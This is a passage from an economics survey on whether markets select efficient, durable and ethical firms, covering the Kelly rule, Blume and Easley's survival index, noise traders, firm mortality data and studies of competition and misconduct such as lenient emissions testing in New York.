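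Now suppose customers want the two goods in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If A grows too large, there is more *x* than anyone can use, its price collapses and A makes a heavy loss. In the next period *x* is scarce, so A makes a large profit and grows too large again. These swings fade and C and D die out if customers can easily replace one good with the other, but if customers can hardly do so, the swings continue forever and only the wasteful firms C and D survive. In Blume and Easley's simulations, this happens once a 1% rise in the relative price of a good cuts the relative quantity bought by less than about 0.12%.

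The price swings help C and D because each makes more of its second good than the specialist does, so it loses less when its main good is cheap. At a steady price of 1 for both goods, a unit of input earns A 1.10 and C 1.05. Now suppose that *x* sells for 1.8 and *y* for 0.1 in one period, and the other way round in the next. A still earns more than C on average. But if both reinvest everything, A's capital is multiplied by 1.81 in the first period and 0.28 in the second, which leaves 51% of it, while C's is multiplied by 1.635 and then 0.36, which leaves 59%.

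If A and B merged, the combined firm could move money between its two halves, and C and D would disappear. In the simulations, an inventor who discovers A's method when only C and D exist loses her capital, even if she starts with a third of the industry's total.

The example requires an extreme kind of demand and owners who foresee each glut but can't move their money elsewhere. Most industries are not like that, so inefficient firms probably seldom win this way. But the example still proves that a better method can lose even if the people using it make no mistakes, and that a high average return is not enough for survival if the return varies widely.

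A large firm can also hurt its rivals through prices. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* showed that a firm with market power may improve its relative chances of survival by giving up profit, if doing so costs its competitors more. Suppose that two firms can each make a product for $10 a unit, and that the price is $100 minus the total number of units they make. If each makes 30 units, both earn $900, and neither could earn more by changing only its own output. If one firm raises its output to 45 while the other stays at 30, the price falls from $40 to $25. The firm that expanded then earns $675, which is less than before but more than its rival's $450. The argument that profit-maximising firms survive best is therefore weaker in industries with a few large firms than in those with many small ones.

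### The Kelly rule

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out what share of one's money to stake in a series of favourable bets. His result provides a simple way to test speed against durability. Suppose a firm stakes part of its capital each round on a project with a 60% chance of success. The firm gains an amount equal to its stake if the project succeeds and loses the stake if it fails.

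The expected gain is 20% of whatever the firm stakes, so to maximise it the firm should stake everything. But then the first failure would bankrupt it. Even smaller stakes can be too large, because gains and losses multiply. A firm that gains 40% and then loses 40% has 84% of its original capital, not 100%. The long-run growth rate for a stake *f*, as a share of capital, is

*g* = 0.6 × ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 × ln(1 − *f*)

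This is highest at *f* = 0.2. At even odds, the Kelly stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 60% minus 40%. The table below compares a cautious firm that stakes this amount with a bold firm that stakes twice as much.

| | Cautious firm (stakes 20%) | Bold firm (stakes 40%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected gain per round | 4% | 8% |
| Long-run growth per round | 2.0% | −0.2% |
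| Typical size after 100 rounds (start = 1) | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| Average size after 100 rounds | 50 | 2,200 |
| Size after ten wins in a row | 6.2 | 29 |

The typical bold firm has lost money after 100 rounds, although every bet was in its favour. The average of 2,200 comes from a very few bold firms that won far more than 60% of their bets. Only about 13% of bold firms would be ahead of a cautious firm that had the same wins and losses.

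The biggest winners are bold and lucky, as Alchian expected of an uncertain world. About six in 1,000 bold firms win ten times in a row and grow to 29 times their starting size, while a cautious firm with the same luck grows to six times its starting size.

The Kelly stake maximises growth, but it is risky. A firm that always stakes 20% has a 40% to 50% chance of falling to half its starting size or less at some point, a fall that might make a bank call in its loans. A firm that stakes 10% has about a one-in-ten chance of falling that far, and it still grows by 1.5% a round. A firm that wants to be durable should therefore usually stake less than the Kelly stake, since it gives up little growth by doing so.

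Kelly took the odds as fixed, but in a market the odds are prices, which depend on what everyone else is doing. Blume and Easley showed in a 1992 paper, described in their survey, that a similar rule still wins. Suppose one investor saves at least as large a share of wealth as anyone else and divides the savings among possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. If nobody else follows an equally good rule, that investor ends up owning everything. Perfectly rational investors with other attitudes to risk may lose their wealth to people whose rules make no sense as rational choices. Selection in this model rewards growth in wealth, so reasoning well helps only to the extent that it leads to growth.

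### The survival index

If growth in wealth decides who survives, one would like to know how much good judgement is worth compared with patience. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, set out the answer they had published in 2006. It applies when markets are complete, meaning that people can bet on every possible outcome, and when the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds. In the simplest case, where each period is like another toss of the same coin, each investor has a survival index:

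survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy

The discount factor measures patience. An investor with a factor of 0.98 values a unit of satisfaction next year at 98% of one now. Relative entropy measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth. It is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all outcomes, where *p* is an outcome's true probability and *q* is the probability the investor gives it. It is zero if the investor's beliefs are exactly right. Any investor whose index is lower than someone else's eventually loses everything.

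Suppose a coin is fair. Ann has a discount factor of 0.98 but believes heads comes up 57% of the time. Bob has a discount factor of 0.97 and knows the coin is fair.

Ann: ln(0.98) − 0.0099 = −0.0301

Bob: ln(0.97) − 0 = −0.0305

Ann has the higher index, so she outlasts Bob despite being wrong. If she believed 58% instead, she would lose.

If Ann and Bob both have logarithmic utility, each spends a fixed share of their wealth and bets the rest in proportion to their beliefs. Ann bets 98% of her wealth on each toss, with 57% of that on heads. Bob bets 97% of his, half on each side. Ann's wealth rises by 15.2% relative to Bob's after heads and falls by 13.1% after tails, so after one of each she has gained about 0.07% on him. Her mistaken belief loses her money, but Bob's extra spending costs him slightly more. If they were equally patient, Ann would fall behind Bob by 2% with every such pair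 of tosses.

Market prices in this example are an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. As Bob's share of wealth shrinks, the price of a bet that pays $1 on heads moves towards 57 cents, ignoring interest, and stays there, so the price remains wrong even after selection is complete. Prices do become correct when all investors are equally patient and at least one knows the true probabilities.

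The index identifies the eventual winner, but that winner can take so long to pull ahead that the index may be a poor guide to who is richer over any practical period. Ann's advantage is so small that her wealth takes about 1,900 tosses to double relative to Bob's, and for roughly the first 150,000 tosses luck affects who is ahead more than her advantage does. Discount factors like these suggest that each toss represents about a year. Even when the two are equally patient, Bob's correct beliefs need about 200 tosses to outweigh luck.

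Several investors may also have the same index. If the true probability is 50%, Ann believes 60% and Carl believes 40%, they are equally far from the truth, so they have the same index if they are equally patient. Neither ever drives the other out. Their shares of wealth wander at random, and each sometimes holds nearly everything, so the price keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents.

Attitudes to risk don't affect the index. This is surprising after the Kelly example, but Kelly's odds were fixed, whereas prices in complete markets adjust to what people want to hold. Blume and Easley also show that this result fails if total resources grow or shrink without limit. Survival then also depends on how willing investors are to let their consumption vary over time, and an investor with a lower index can win if the economy grows fast enough.

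### When investors cannot bet against each other

The survival index depends on Bob being able to take the other side of Ann's bets. Blume and Easley give an example in which two investors can save only by buying the same asset, so neither can bet against the other. The first knows it will double their money, while the second wrongly thinks it will triple their money. Both earn the same return, but the second saves more because he expects a higher one. The first investor's share of their combined wealth falls from half to about 2.5% in nine periods.

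With a return of two, the first investor is right to spend more now and save less. To profit from the other's error, she would need a second asset, such as a claim that pays out only if the return is two. If one existed, the optimist would eventually lose everything. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, and it wouldn't work if the investors had logarithmic utility, because the amount they saved wouldn't depend on the return they expected. But the lack of a second asset is realistic. Investors who think a private company's prospects are poor can decline to buy its shares, but they usually have no easy way to bet against it.

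This matters for firms because of Friedman's remark that a business which doesn't behave like a maximiser needs money from outside. Blume and Easley added investors to their 2002 model to see how long such money could last. If every investor forecasts correctly, no inefficient firm gets funded, so selection has none to remove. If some forecast wrongly, an inefficient firm lasts as long as its backers have money. In one example, an investor forecasts the prices that would hold if everyone forecast correctly, while another always puts an eighth of his wealth into an inferior technology. The first investor's forecasts are wrong as long as the second has enough money to move prices, and she takes over only if she starts with more than 99.9% of the wealth. In this example, she needs to know how the actual investors will behave as well as how a sensible market would.

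In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) had made a stronger claim when they concluded that noise traders, who trade on useless information, would very probably come to hold most of the wealth, despite taking excessive risks and spending more. In their model, noise traders misjudge how much returns vary, and may therefore take too much risk. As long as their trades don't affect prices, they can earn higher expected returns than sensible investors who dislike risk just as much.

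Blume and Easley object that noise traders who owned most of the market would surely affect prices, and sensible investors could then profit from their errors. They also criticise how De Long and colleagues add up the group's wealth. De Long and colleagues accept that any particular noise trader will probably do badly, but expect a lucky few to do well enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley reply that in any population of fixed size, each noise trader's share of wealth eventually falls to zero, so the group's share must too. The opposite result appears only if one takes the number of traders to infinity before taking time to infinity.

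If 1,000 bold and 1,000 cautious firms from the Kelly example all bet on separate projects at fixed odds, 58% of the bold firms are smaller after 20 rounds than when they began. Yet the bold firms as a group should hold about 68% of the capital, because the lucky ones have grown so much. This lead doesn't last, and by roughly 900 rounds even the luckiest bold firm is likely to be behind a cautious firm with the same luck.

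Blume and Easley are therefore right about the very long run. But if a round is a major investment that takes a year or two to pay off, no industry will last 900 rounds. Over 20 rounds, the calculation of De Long and colleagues is a better guide to which firms hold the capital. That calculation assumes that the bold firms succeed or fail independently. If they all bet on the same event, such as rapid growth in demand for one product, there will be no lucky few whose gains make up for the others' losses. The most likely outcome after 20 rounds is then that every bold firm is about 5% smaller than at the start and every cautious firm is 50% larger.

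When firms have separate projects, bold firms as a group gain capital for a long time, but anyone who has to depend on a single firm is better off with a cautious one.

### Selection by noisy results

The bold firms took risks that the cautious firms avoided, but selection can also favour the wrong firms when all of them face the same risks. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) mentions several earlier explanations, including two in which selection acts too early. Nelson and Winter had observed that if firms start small, a method that is efficient only on a large scale may lose to one that suits small firms. Denrell and James March simulated firms with a technology that performs poorly at first but improves with practice, and found that these firms tended to close before the technology became good.

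Denrell, Liu and Le Mens left out these complications. Their simulation has 50 firms, and a firm's performance is its skill plus its luck. Each firm has a skill of either 0 or 1 and draws its luck once, when it enters. Neither changes afterwards. In each period, the worst-performing 10% of firms close, and new firms, half of them skilled, replace them.

When luck follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the share of skilled firms rises over time. When luck follows a distribution with a long tail, so that a few firms are extraordinarily lucky, the share rises and then falls back towards 50%, so a firm that has survived 100 periods is less likely to be skilled than one that has survived 20.

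This happens because each round removes the weakest firms, which raises the standard for survival. After many rounds a firm needs extreme performance to remain, and extreme performance may have little to do with skill. With normally distributed luck, the skilled share rises from 76% of firms that score above 1 to 94% of those that score above 3. With long-tailed luck, it falls from 67% of firms that score above 1 to 53% of those that score above 10. A firm with no skill needs only slightly more luck than a skilled one to score above 10, and with a long tail that extra luck is almost as common.

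The result depends on luck lasting. If firms draw new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms keeps rising even with a long tail, because a firm must pass many separate tests and luck rarely helps with all of them. The problem can return if each period's luck adds to the luck from earlier periods, provided that the market removes a large enough share of firms each time. Much of the luck in business probably lasts, since an early contract, a patent or cheap funding can help a firm for years, much as the players in Borel's coin game kept their early leads.

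Denrell and colleagues point out that average performance improves throughout, so customers who care only about results have no reason to complain. But under these conditions, people who want to learn from the survivors should study firms that have lasted a moderate time instead of the oldest ones. A manager who copies the most visible winners may be copying habits that had nothing to do with their success.

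## 1977 to 2025: company records on the strength of selection and the life of firms

In most of these models, an industry changes because some firms replace others. In 1977 the American sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman made a similar claim about real organisations. They argued that organisations find it hard to change because they have already spent money on particular buildings and skills, their departments defend their own budgets, and outsiders expect them to keep doing what they have always done. Most therefore adapt badly when conditions change, and new organisations of a different kind replace them.

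In 1984 Hannan and Freeman added that selection produces this inertia. Customers and lenders prefer organisations that deliver the same thing every time and can account for what they did, which requires fixed procedures. A reorganisation disrupts those procedures, so it may raise the risk of closure for a while, even if it would have helped in the end. The argument concerns core features, such as an organisation's goals, lines of authority and main technology. A firm can change its suppliers or prices much more easily.

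Organisational ecology, as this approach became known, also borrowed from biology a contrast between fast colonisers and efficient competitors. In the simplest version, the number of firms of a given kind grows at the rate

*r* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

where *N* is the total number of firms already in the market, *r* is how fast this kind multiplies in an empty market, and *K* is the number of firms at which it stops growing. Take colonisers with an *r* of 100% a year and a *K* of 80, and competitors with an *r* of 30% and a *K* of 100. When the market has ten firms, colonisers grow by 88% a year and competitors by 27%. When it has ninety, colonisers shrink by about 13% a year while competitors still grow by 3%. The same market thus favours speed at first and efficiency later, although neither kind of firm has changed.

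### Efficient plants and plants with customers

Efficiency is an obvious possible explanation for why some firms survive and others are replaced, but most company records show only revenue, which also depends on prices. For example, two concrete plants might have the same workers, machines and materials. One makes 1,000 cubic yards and sells them at $50 each, and the other makes 900 and sells them at $60. The first plant earns $50,000 and the second earns $54,000, so the second is more productive by the usual revenue-based measure, even though it makes less concrete from the same inputs.

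*Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, working paper 2005, final version 2008) avoided this problem by studying eleven products that vary little in quality, including concrete, sugar, white bread, petrol and ice. For these products, US manufacturing censuses between 1982 and 1997 recorded both the quantity a plant sold and its revenue. The sample has 17,669 observations, and about 20% of plants were gone by the next census five years later.

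Foster and her co-authors estimated how much a plant should sell at its price, and counted any sales above that as stronger demand. Popular plants may charge more, which could make high prices seem to attract customers. To avoid this error, the researchers based the estimate on price differences that came from differences in efficiency.

Both efficiency and demand helped plants survive, but demand helped more. A plant with demand one standard deviation above average was 5.0 percentage points less likely to exit within five years, while the same advantage in efficiency reduced the chance by only 1.2 points. For a plant with a typical exit risk of 20%, the demand advantage lowered the risk to about 15% and the efficiency advantage to about 19%. Demand differs more between plants than efficiency does, and the differences last longer, so they probably affect an owner's expected profits more.

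This fits Alchian's view that markets select on profit, since profit depends on both. It supports the idea that customers reward better products less strongly, because the measure of demand is whatever price and efficiency leave unexplained, which may reflect a good location or a lack of nearby rivals. For example, a concrete plant beside a large building site has strong demand regardless of how well its managers run it.

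New plants were more efficient than existing ones, but they faced weaker demand, and the larger ones charged noticeably lower prices. A new plant can therefore be better at making concrete and still close for lack of customers. Because new plants charge less, measures based on revenue miss much of their efficiency advantage. This evidence is about plants, though, and a company that closes one may keep running others.

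### Within and between effects

Hannan and Freeman's argument suggests that industries should improve mainly through replacement. One can check this by splitting productivity growth into the within effect and the between effect:

change in an industry's productivity = sum of (average share × change in productivity) + sum of (change in share × average productivity)

The sums run over all firms, and the averages are over the two years compared. Suppose two firms each employ half of an industry's workers. One produces 100 per worker and the other 60, so the average is 80. A year later they produce 104 and 64, and the more productive firm has 55% of the workers, so the average is 86. Four points of the increase are the within effect, because each firm improved by four, and the other two are the between effect, because workers moved to the more productive firm.

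Dosi and colleagues applied this formula to 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees, mostly between 2000 and 2007. They also measured the share of variation in sales growth that productivity could account for, first year by year and then using averages over three or four years. The figures below are for the median industry in each country.

| Country | Firms | Between effect as a share of productivity growth | Yearly sales growth explained by productivity | Longer-run sales growth explained by productivity |
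|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| France | 15,371 | 10% | 19% | about 10% |
| Germany | 7,296 | −1% | 18% | about 15% |
| United Kingdom | 10,428 | 6% | 14% | about 10% |
| United States | 3,049 | 9% | 15% | about 15% |

In all four countries, productivity rose almost entirely because firms improved themselves. A negative between effect, as in Germany, means that workers moved on balance to less productive firms. The figures show no sign that selection was stronger in Britain and the United States, despite their less regulated markets. No industry stood out consistently across the four countries. In textiles, for example, the between effect was 57% of productivity growth in France and negative in the other three.

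The formula measures a firm's share by its workforce, so a firm that automates and wins customers may appear to lose share. Firms can also disappear from these databases just by failing to report, so Dosi and colleagues could not measure the effect of firms entering and closing.

Foster and colleagues could measure that effect for their eleven products. Productivity rose by an average of 5.1% over five years. About 1.35 percentage points of this, or a quarter, came from new plants replacing those that closed. Improvement within surviving plants contributed between 3.4 and 4.0 points, which left little for shifts of business among survivors. So in these industries, selection worked more through entry and closure than through customers moving between established plants.

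Even so, most of the productivity growth came from within firms. This is some evidence against a strong version of Hannan and Freeman's theory, but firms could improve steadily and still be unable to change in the respects the theory is about. A bakery that buys a better oven, for example, raises its productivity without changing its goals or lines of authority.

### Whether productive and profitable firms grow faster

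The link between productivity and sales growth is a better test of selection than the between effect, which measures selection only indirectly. The 14% to 19% in the table corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. If both quantities followed a bell curve, a firm with above-average productivity would have roughly a 63% chance of above-average growth, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

Nearly all of this link came from changes in productivity. Firms whose productivity was rising tended to grow, but firms that were already much more productive than the rest grew hardly any faster. That contradicts the version of the replicator equation in which a firm's share rises if its productivity is above average.

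Dosi and colleagues suggest that the industries in the data are too broad. A small Fiat does not compete with a Ferrari, so a difference in output per worker between their factories means little. Either carmaker could gain customers from its direct rivals by improving. Another possible explanation is that sales enter both measures. If a firm fills more orders with the same staff, its output per worker and sales rise together, even if no customer chose it for its efficiency. In that case, selection is weaker than the table suggests.

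*Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, an earlier study of French and Italian manufacturers by Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, reported an even weaker link. It found that productivity typically explained less than 5% of the variation in growth, and most often less than 3%. Later papers quote the range as 3% to 5%. These figures are probably too low. The paper's formula already gives productivity's share of all variation in growth, and its values average about 12% in both countries. The text seems to treat these values as shares of only the variation that the statistical model explains, and so scales them down a second time. When the study used averages over four or five years, however, the formula itself gave only about 4%.

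The French and Italian data also cast doubt on Nelson and Winter's assumption that firms grow by reinvesting their profits. More productive firms were clearly more profitable, but more profitable firms grew only slightly faster. The owners may have taken the profits out, or may not have wanted to run a bigger firm.

Established firms might be a poor test of selection, since they have already survived the years when most closures happen. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, therefore used a survey that followed American firms founded in 2004 until 2011. The survey kept track of firms that closed, so it was not limited to survivors. The researchers dropped firms with incomplete accounts for the first two years, which left 863 firms for the growth analysis and may have removed some early failures.

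Productivity accounted for 19% to 21% of the variation in these firms' growth, again almost entirely through changes in productivity. Profitability accounted for 1.4%. The paper lists thirteen earlier studies of profitability and growth. Six found essentially no link, and one, of South Korean firms, found a negative link.

Productivity explained 11% of the variation in high-technology industries and 20% in other industries. One reason the researchers give is that innovative projects often pay off late, and credit can keep a firm going until they do. If so, the decisions of lenders and investors may matter more than current efficiency in high-technology industries.

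Canadian tax records suggest that the most productive firms may grow more slowly than average ones. Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, found that growth in fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, first rises with labour productivity and then falls. They also found that industries grow more slowly when their firms differ more in productivity, with growth 0.06 percentage points lower for each 1% increase in the spread.

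The second finding follows from the first. Suppose firms of middling productivity grow by 5% a year and those at either extreme by 2%. An industry made up only of middling firms then grows by 5%. If half of them become very productive and the other half very unproductive, growth falls to 2%, although average productivity may be the same. A very productive firm might need few new machines, so its assets could grow slowly without it losing customers.

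### Many closures with little selection

About half of all new firms close within five years. This figure measures turnover, not the strength of selection, which depends on how much closure rates differ between kinds of firm.

Two hypothetical industries each start with equal numbers of careful and careless firms and have no new entrants. In the first, 10% of both kinds close every year. After ten years, about two-thirds of the firms have closed, but half of those left are still careful. In the second, 8% of careful firms and 12% of careless ones close every year. After ten years, almost the same number of firms have closed, but 61% of the survivors are careful.

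Real closures lie between these cases and a perfect sorting of good firms from bad. Among the new American firms, 53% of those that closed came from the bottom two-fifths of the productivity ranking, but 29% came from the top two-fifths. The yearly closure rate was 9.1% in the bottom fifth and 4.3% in the top fifth. At these rates, if firms stayed in the same fifth for seven years, 51% of the bottom group would survive, compared with 74% of the top group.

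Unlike growth, closure depended more on a firm's level of productivity than on recent changes in it. But productivity accounted for only about 6% of the variation in closures and profitability for less than 1%, while the year, industry and state together accounted for around 40%. When Dosi and colleagues added owner characteristics, such as age, education and work experience, these accounted for about 11%, more than productivity did.

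Owners affect how long firms survive partly because they decide when to close them. An owner may keep a poor business going because she enjoys the work, or close a sound one because she has been offered a better job. Some of the closures in the records are therefore not failures, and some firms survive only because their owners are unwilling to close them.

Fontanelli (2023) notes in *Theories of market selection* that productivity gaps within industries are wide and very persistent. In British manufacturing, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average produces more than three times as much per worker as one the same distance below. If markets removed weak firms quickly, the survivors would become similar in productivity.

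### How long listed companies last

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) measures durability more directly, by tracking how long companies last. It covers more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009, and counts a company as born when its sales reports began and dead when they stopped.

Estimates of how long companies last depend on how one treats those that are still alive. Daepp and her colleagues first looked only at companies that were born and died within the period, and found that half were gone after about seven years. This figure is too low because it leaves out every company that outlived the study. When they included the survivors, the death rate was 5.8% a year, so half of companies disappear within about 12 years. The records also show suspiciously few deaths before 1975, probably because companies that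 had already gone never entered the database. Leaving out those years gave a similar rate of 5.1% a year.

Listed companies disappeared at roughly the same rate at every age and in every industry. A company listed for thirty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for five. In Borel's coin game, by contrast, a pair becomes much less likely to finish the longer it has played.

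A constant rate also limits how much companies can differ in durability. If half of them had a 2% chance of dying each year and the other half a 10% chance, the overall rate would fall from 6% to 3.3% after twenty years, because most of the fragile companies would have gone. No fall that large appears in the data, although one could be hidden if durable companies become more fragile with age, for example because their products go out of date. Slightly fewer companies disappear in their first few years than a constant rate implies, perhaps because they still have the money they raised, and somewhat more may reach a very old age.

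Most of these deaths were not business failures. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45.1% of them, while bankruptcy caused 4.5% and liquidation 3.5%. Another 15.2% of the companies had left the stock exchange, and for 28% the recorded cause was "other".

A merger may rescue a failing company or reward a successful one, and the buyer may keep the acquired firm's methods or scrap them. In their study of new firms, Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri left out firms that had been sold, reasoning that a firm that attracts a buyer has probably done well. One can't tell from the death rate of listed companies how strongly markets select against a given way of doing business without knowing what happened after each sale.

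### Companies owned by foundations

If nearly half of all company deaths are takeovers, a company that nobody can buy should last longer. Many large Danish companies, including Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, are controlled by industrial foundations, which are non-profit bodies that have no owners and usually have a duty to keep the company going. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and co-authors, 2018) compared such companies with other Danish firms and found that they borrowed less, changed managers less often and survived longer.

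Some of this advantage may be almost automatic. Excluding all mergers would lower the North American death rate from 5.8% to 3.2% and raise the time by which half of the companies have gone from 12 years to 22, even if the companies were no better at serving customers. Low debt should help as well. A foundation also has less reason than an impatient owner to take cash out, and taking cash out shortened firms' lives in Dutta and Radner's model.

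The comparison is vulnerable to a form of survivorship bias, because founders usually hand over companies that have already succeeded. Suppose every company has a 5.8% chance of disappearing each year, whoever owns it, and founders transfer some companies to foundations at the age of 30. Only 10% of all companies would then reach the age of 40, but 56% of the foundation-owned ones would, because they had to reach 30 to be transferred. A fair comparison would measure survival from the transfer and match each company with another of the same age, size and industry. Even then, the results might be biased if founders choose foundation ownership for companies they expect to last.

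### Profit first or growth first

A young firm that can't have both high profit and fast growth has to choose which to pursue first. *Growing profitable or growing from profits* (2009), by Per Davidsson, Paul Steffens and Jason Fitzsimmons, compares the two routes using records of small and medium-sized firms in Sweden and Australia, grouped by profitability and growth and tracked over time. Compared with firms that started with high growth and low profit, those that started with high profit and low growth were more likely to achieve both later and less likely to end up with neither.

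This can be reconciled with the evidence that profit hardly predicts growth. Bottazzi and colleagues found that profitability persists from year to year much more than growth does. On average, a firm whose profitability is ten points above the mean will still be more than nine points above it a year later, while a firm whose growth is ten points above the mean will keep less than two points of that lead.

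Suppose a profitable firm has an 80% chance of staying profitable and an unprofitable one has a 20% chance of becoming profitable. A fast-growing firm has a 55% chance of continuing to grow fast, and a slow-growing one has a 45% chance of speeding up. A profitable but slow-growing firm then has a 36% chance of ending up both profitable and fast-growing, while an unprofitable but fast-growing firm has an 11% chance. Profit does not cause growth in this example. The chances differ because profitability is harder to gain and easier to keep than fast growth.

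This kind of comparison can include only firms that still exist at the later date. If growing without profit makes a firm more likely to close, the comparison understates the disadvantage of doing so. But few small firms have investors who will cover years of losses, so the result may not apply to companies with such investors.

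## 1990 to 2026: tests of whether competition rewards quality and safety

Company records can show that some firms gained customers, but rarely whether those customers got a good or safe product. Economists have studied that question in industries with independent measures of quality, such as hospitals and airlines. Their results conflict less than they first appear to, because the industries differ in what buyers can see and in who suffers when quality is poor.

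### Why buyers may not reward quality

In 1970 the American economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* how a market can drive out good products when buyers can't recognise them. Suppose half of all used cars are good. A good car is worth $10,000 to its owner and $12,000 to a buyer, while a bad one is worth $4,000 to its owner and $5,000 to a buyer. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $8,500. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $5,000 or less. Good cars would sell only if they made up at least about 71% of the total, because the average car would then be worth $10,000 to a buyer.

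A manufacturer has the same problem if she makes her product safer in a way that customers can't check. Her costs are higher than her rivals', but she can't charge more than they do. Akerlof pointed out that guarantees, brand names and professional licences exist partly to deal with this.

Buyers who can judge quality perfectly may still refuse to pay for it if the harm from poor quality falls on other people. A driver, for example, gains almost nothing from making his own exhaust cleaner. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) adds the case of buyers who want something bad for them, such as patients who seek more opioids than they should take.

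The harm may also come after the seller has gone. A firm might be able to spend $5 million now to prevent damage for which it would owe $10 million in ten years. At 5% interest, that future payment is worth $6.1 million today, so prevention pays. But even excluding mergers, about 3.2% of listed companies in North America disappear each year. At that rate, the firm has a 72% chance of still existing in ten years, which reduces the expected payment to $4.4 million in today's money, and prevention no longer pays. If the owners discount the future at 10%, prevention would not pay even if the firm were certain to survive.

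### Whether competition makes owners behave worse

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that competition can spread bad conduct in business even among owners who would rather behave well. One of his examples is child labour. To put numbers on it, suppose that a pair of shoes sells for $20 and costs $18 to make with adult workers or $16 with children. If enough makers hire children and the price falls to $17, a maker who employs only adults loses $1 on every pair and eventually closes.

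If the price falls only to $18.50, she can stay open, but she earns 50 cents a pair instead of $2. Shleifer assumes that owners treat a clear conscience like other things they buy and want less of it when they are poorer, so she may start hiring children too. Child labour can therefore rise because the market selects against owners like her or because they change their own conduct, and a rise would not by itself show that selection was at work.

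Shleifer therefore expects competition to spread bribes that lower a firm's costs much more than bribes that raise them. If a firm bribes an official to avoid a tariff, its costs fall, and its rivals have to pay bribes as well or lose business. But a bribe for a permit the firm was entitled to anyway raises its costs and gives it a reason to complain to the police.

Shleifer applies the same reasoning to competition for capital. During the technology bubble around 2000, a company that exaggerated its earnings could sell its shares at a higher price and so raise money more cheaply. Many young technology companies paid their running costs by issuing shares, and he suggests that some might not have survived without creative accounting.

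Shleifer doubts that public opinion or regulation can do much against cost-cutting competitors, but he is optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer societies pay more for ethical conduct. That may well be right about whole countries over generations, but it doesn't help the shoemaker, who has to stay in business until her customers are willing to pay more for ethical conduct.

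Dewatripont and Tirole argue that competition does not generally make owners behave worse. Suppose a seller could cut a corner that would be worth $1 to each buyer but would harm somebody else. If she refuses, she can keep her customers by lowering her price by $1. Refusing therefore costs her $1 a sale whether she has one rival or twenty, and she will refuse if avoiding the harm from each sale is worth more than $1 to her.

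In symbols, let *a* be her standard of conduct, *b*(*a*) what that standard costs each buyer, and *h*(*a*) what it is worth to her per sale. Her sales depend on what buyers effectively pay, *p* + *b*(*a*), where *p* is the price. If she raises her standard and lowers *p* to keep this total at some level *T*, her sales stay the same. With a unit cost of *c*, her gain per sale is

*T* − *c* + *h*(*a*) − *b*(*a*)

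The best standard maximizes *h*(*a*) − *b*(*a*), which doesn't depend on the number of rivals. More rivals make customers quicker to leave but also reduce the profit on each customer, and the two effects cancel.

This depends on her being free to lower her price. If a regulator fixes the price, she can't compensate her customers, and the more rivals there are, the more customers she loses. It also depends on her having enough profit to give up. If competition has already cut her profit to 60 cents a sale, she can't afford to lower the price by $1. Dewatripont and Tirole also assume, unlike Shleifer, that she minds the harm just as much when she is poorer.

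Even where their result holds, it describes what each owner chooses, not which owners prosper. The seller who refuses still earns $1 less per sale than one who doesn't, so she has less to reinvest. That disadvantage may be small in practice, because profitability only weakly predicts growth in company records.

### Emissions tests in New York

Vehicle testing in New York State meets the conditions under which Dewatripont and Tirole expect competition to do harm. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, and drivers want to pass whether or not their cars are clean. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Most stations also do repairs, which can bring in about $1,100 a year from a typical car before overheads, far more than the test fee. Drivers whose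 cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year.

About 93% of cars passed. Controlling for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, Bennett and colleagues found that each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. This means that about one in eighty of the cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first nearby rival had roughly three times this effect. Over the four years, the estimate implies at least 39,000 extra passes.

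Stations choose where to open, so Bennett and colleagues do not claim to have proved that competition caused the leniency, but several comparisons support that explanation. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition also did not affect the results of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch stations. It did affect the results of cars built before 2001, which are easier to pass fraudulently because the rules let more of their sensors be unready during the test, but it hardly affected those of newer cars.

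New stations responded more strongly to competition than established ones. With no rivals nearby, a new station's pass rate was 0.96 percentage points lower than an established one's. At the estimated rates, new stations became more lenient than established ones only with five or more rivals nearby, and only about 6% of stations had that many. Bennett and colleagues describe new stations as leading a race to the bottom, which seems to overstate these results.

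The study measures how stations behaved, not whether lenient ones outlived strict ones. But stations lost customers after failed tests, so strictness was a disadvantage. Punishment was too rare to offset this. In 2010 the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, together about 1.5% of stations.

Less competition would not necessarily help in such a market. Three German carmakers agreed to limit the size of the tanks that hold the fluid for cleaning diesel exhaust. The smaller tanks gave buyers more boot space but exposed other people to more pollution.

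### English hospitals under two sets of rules

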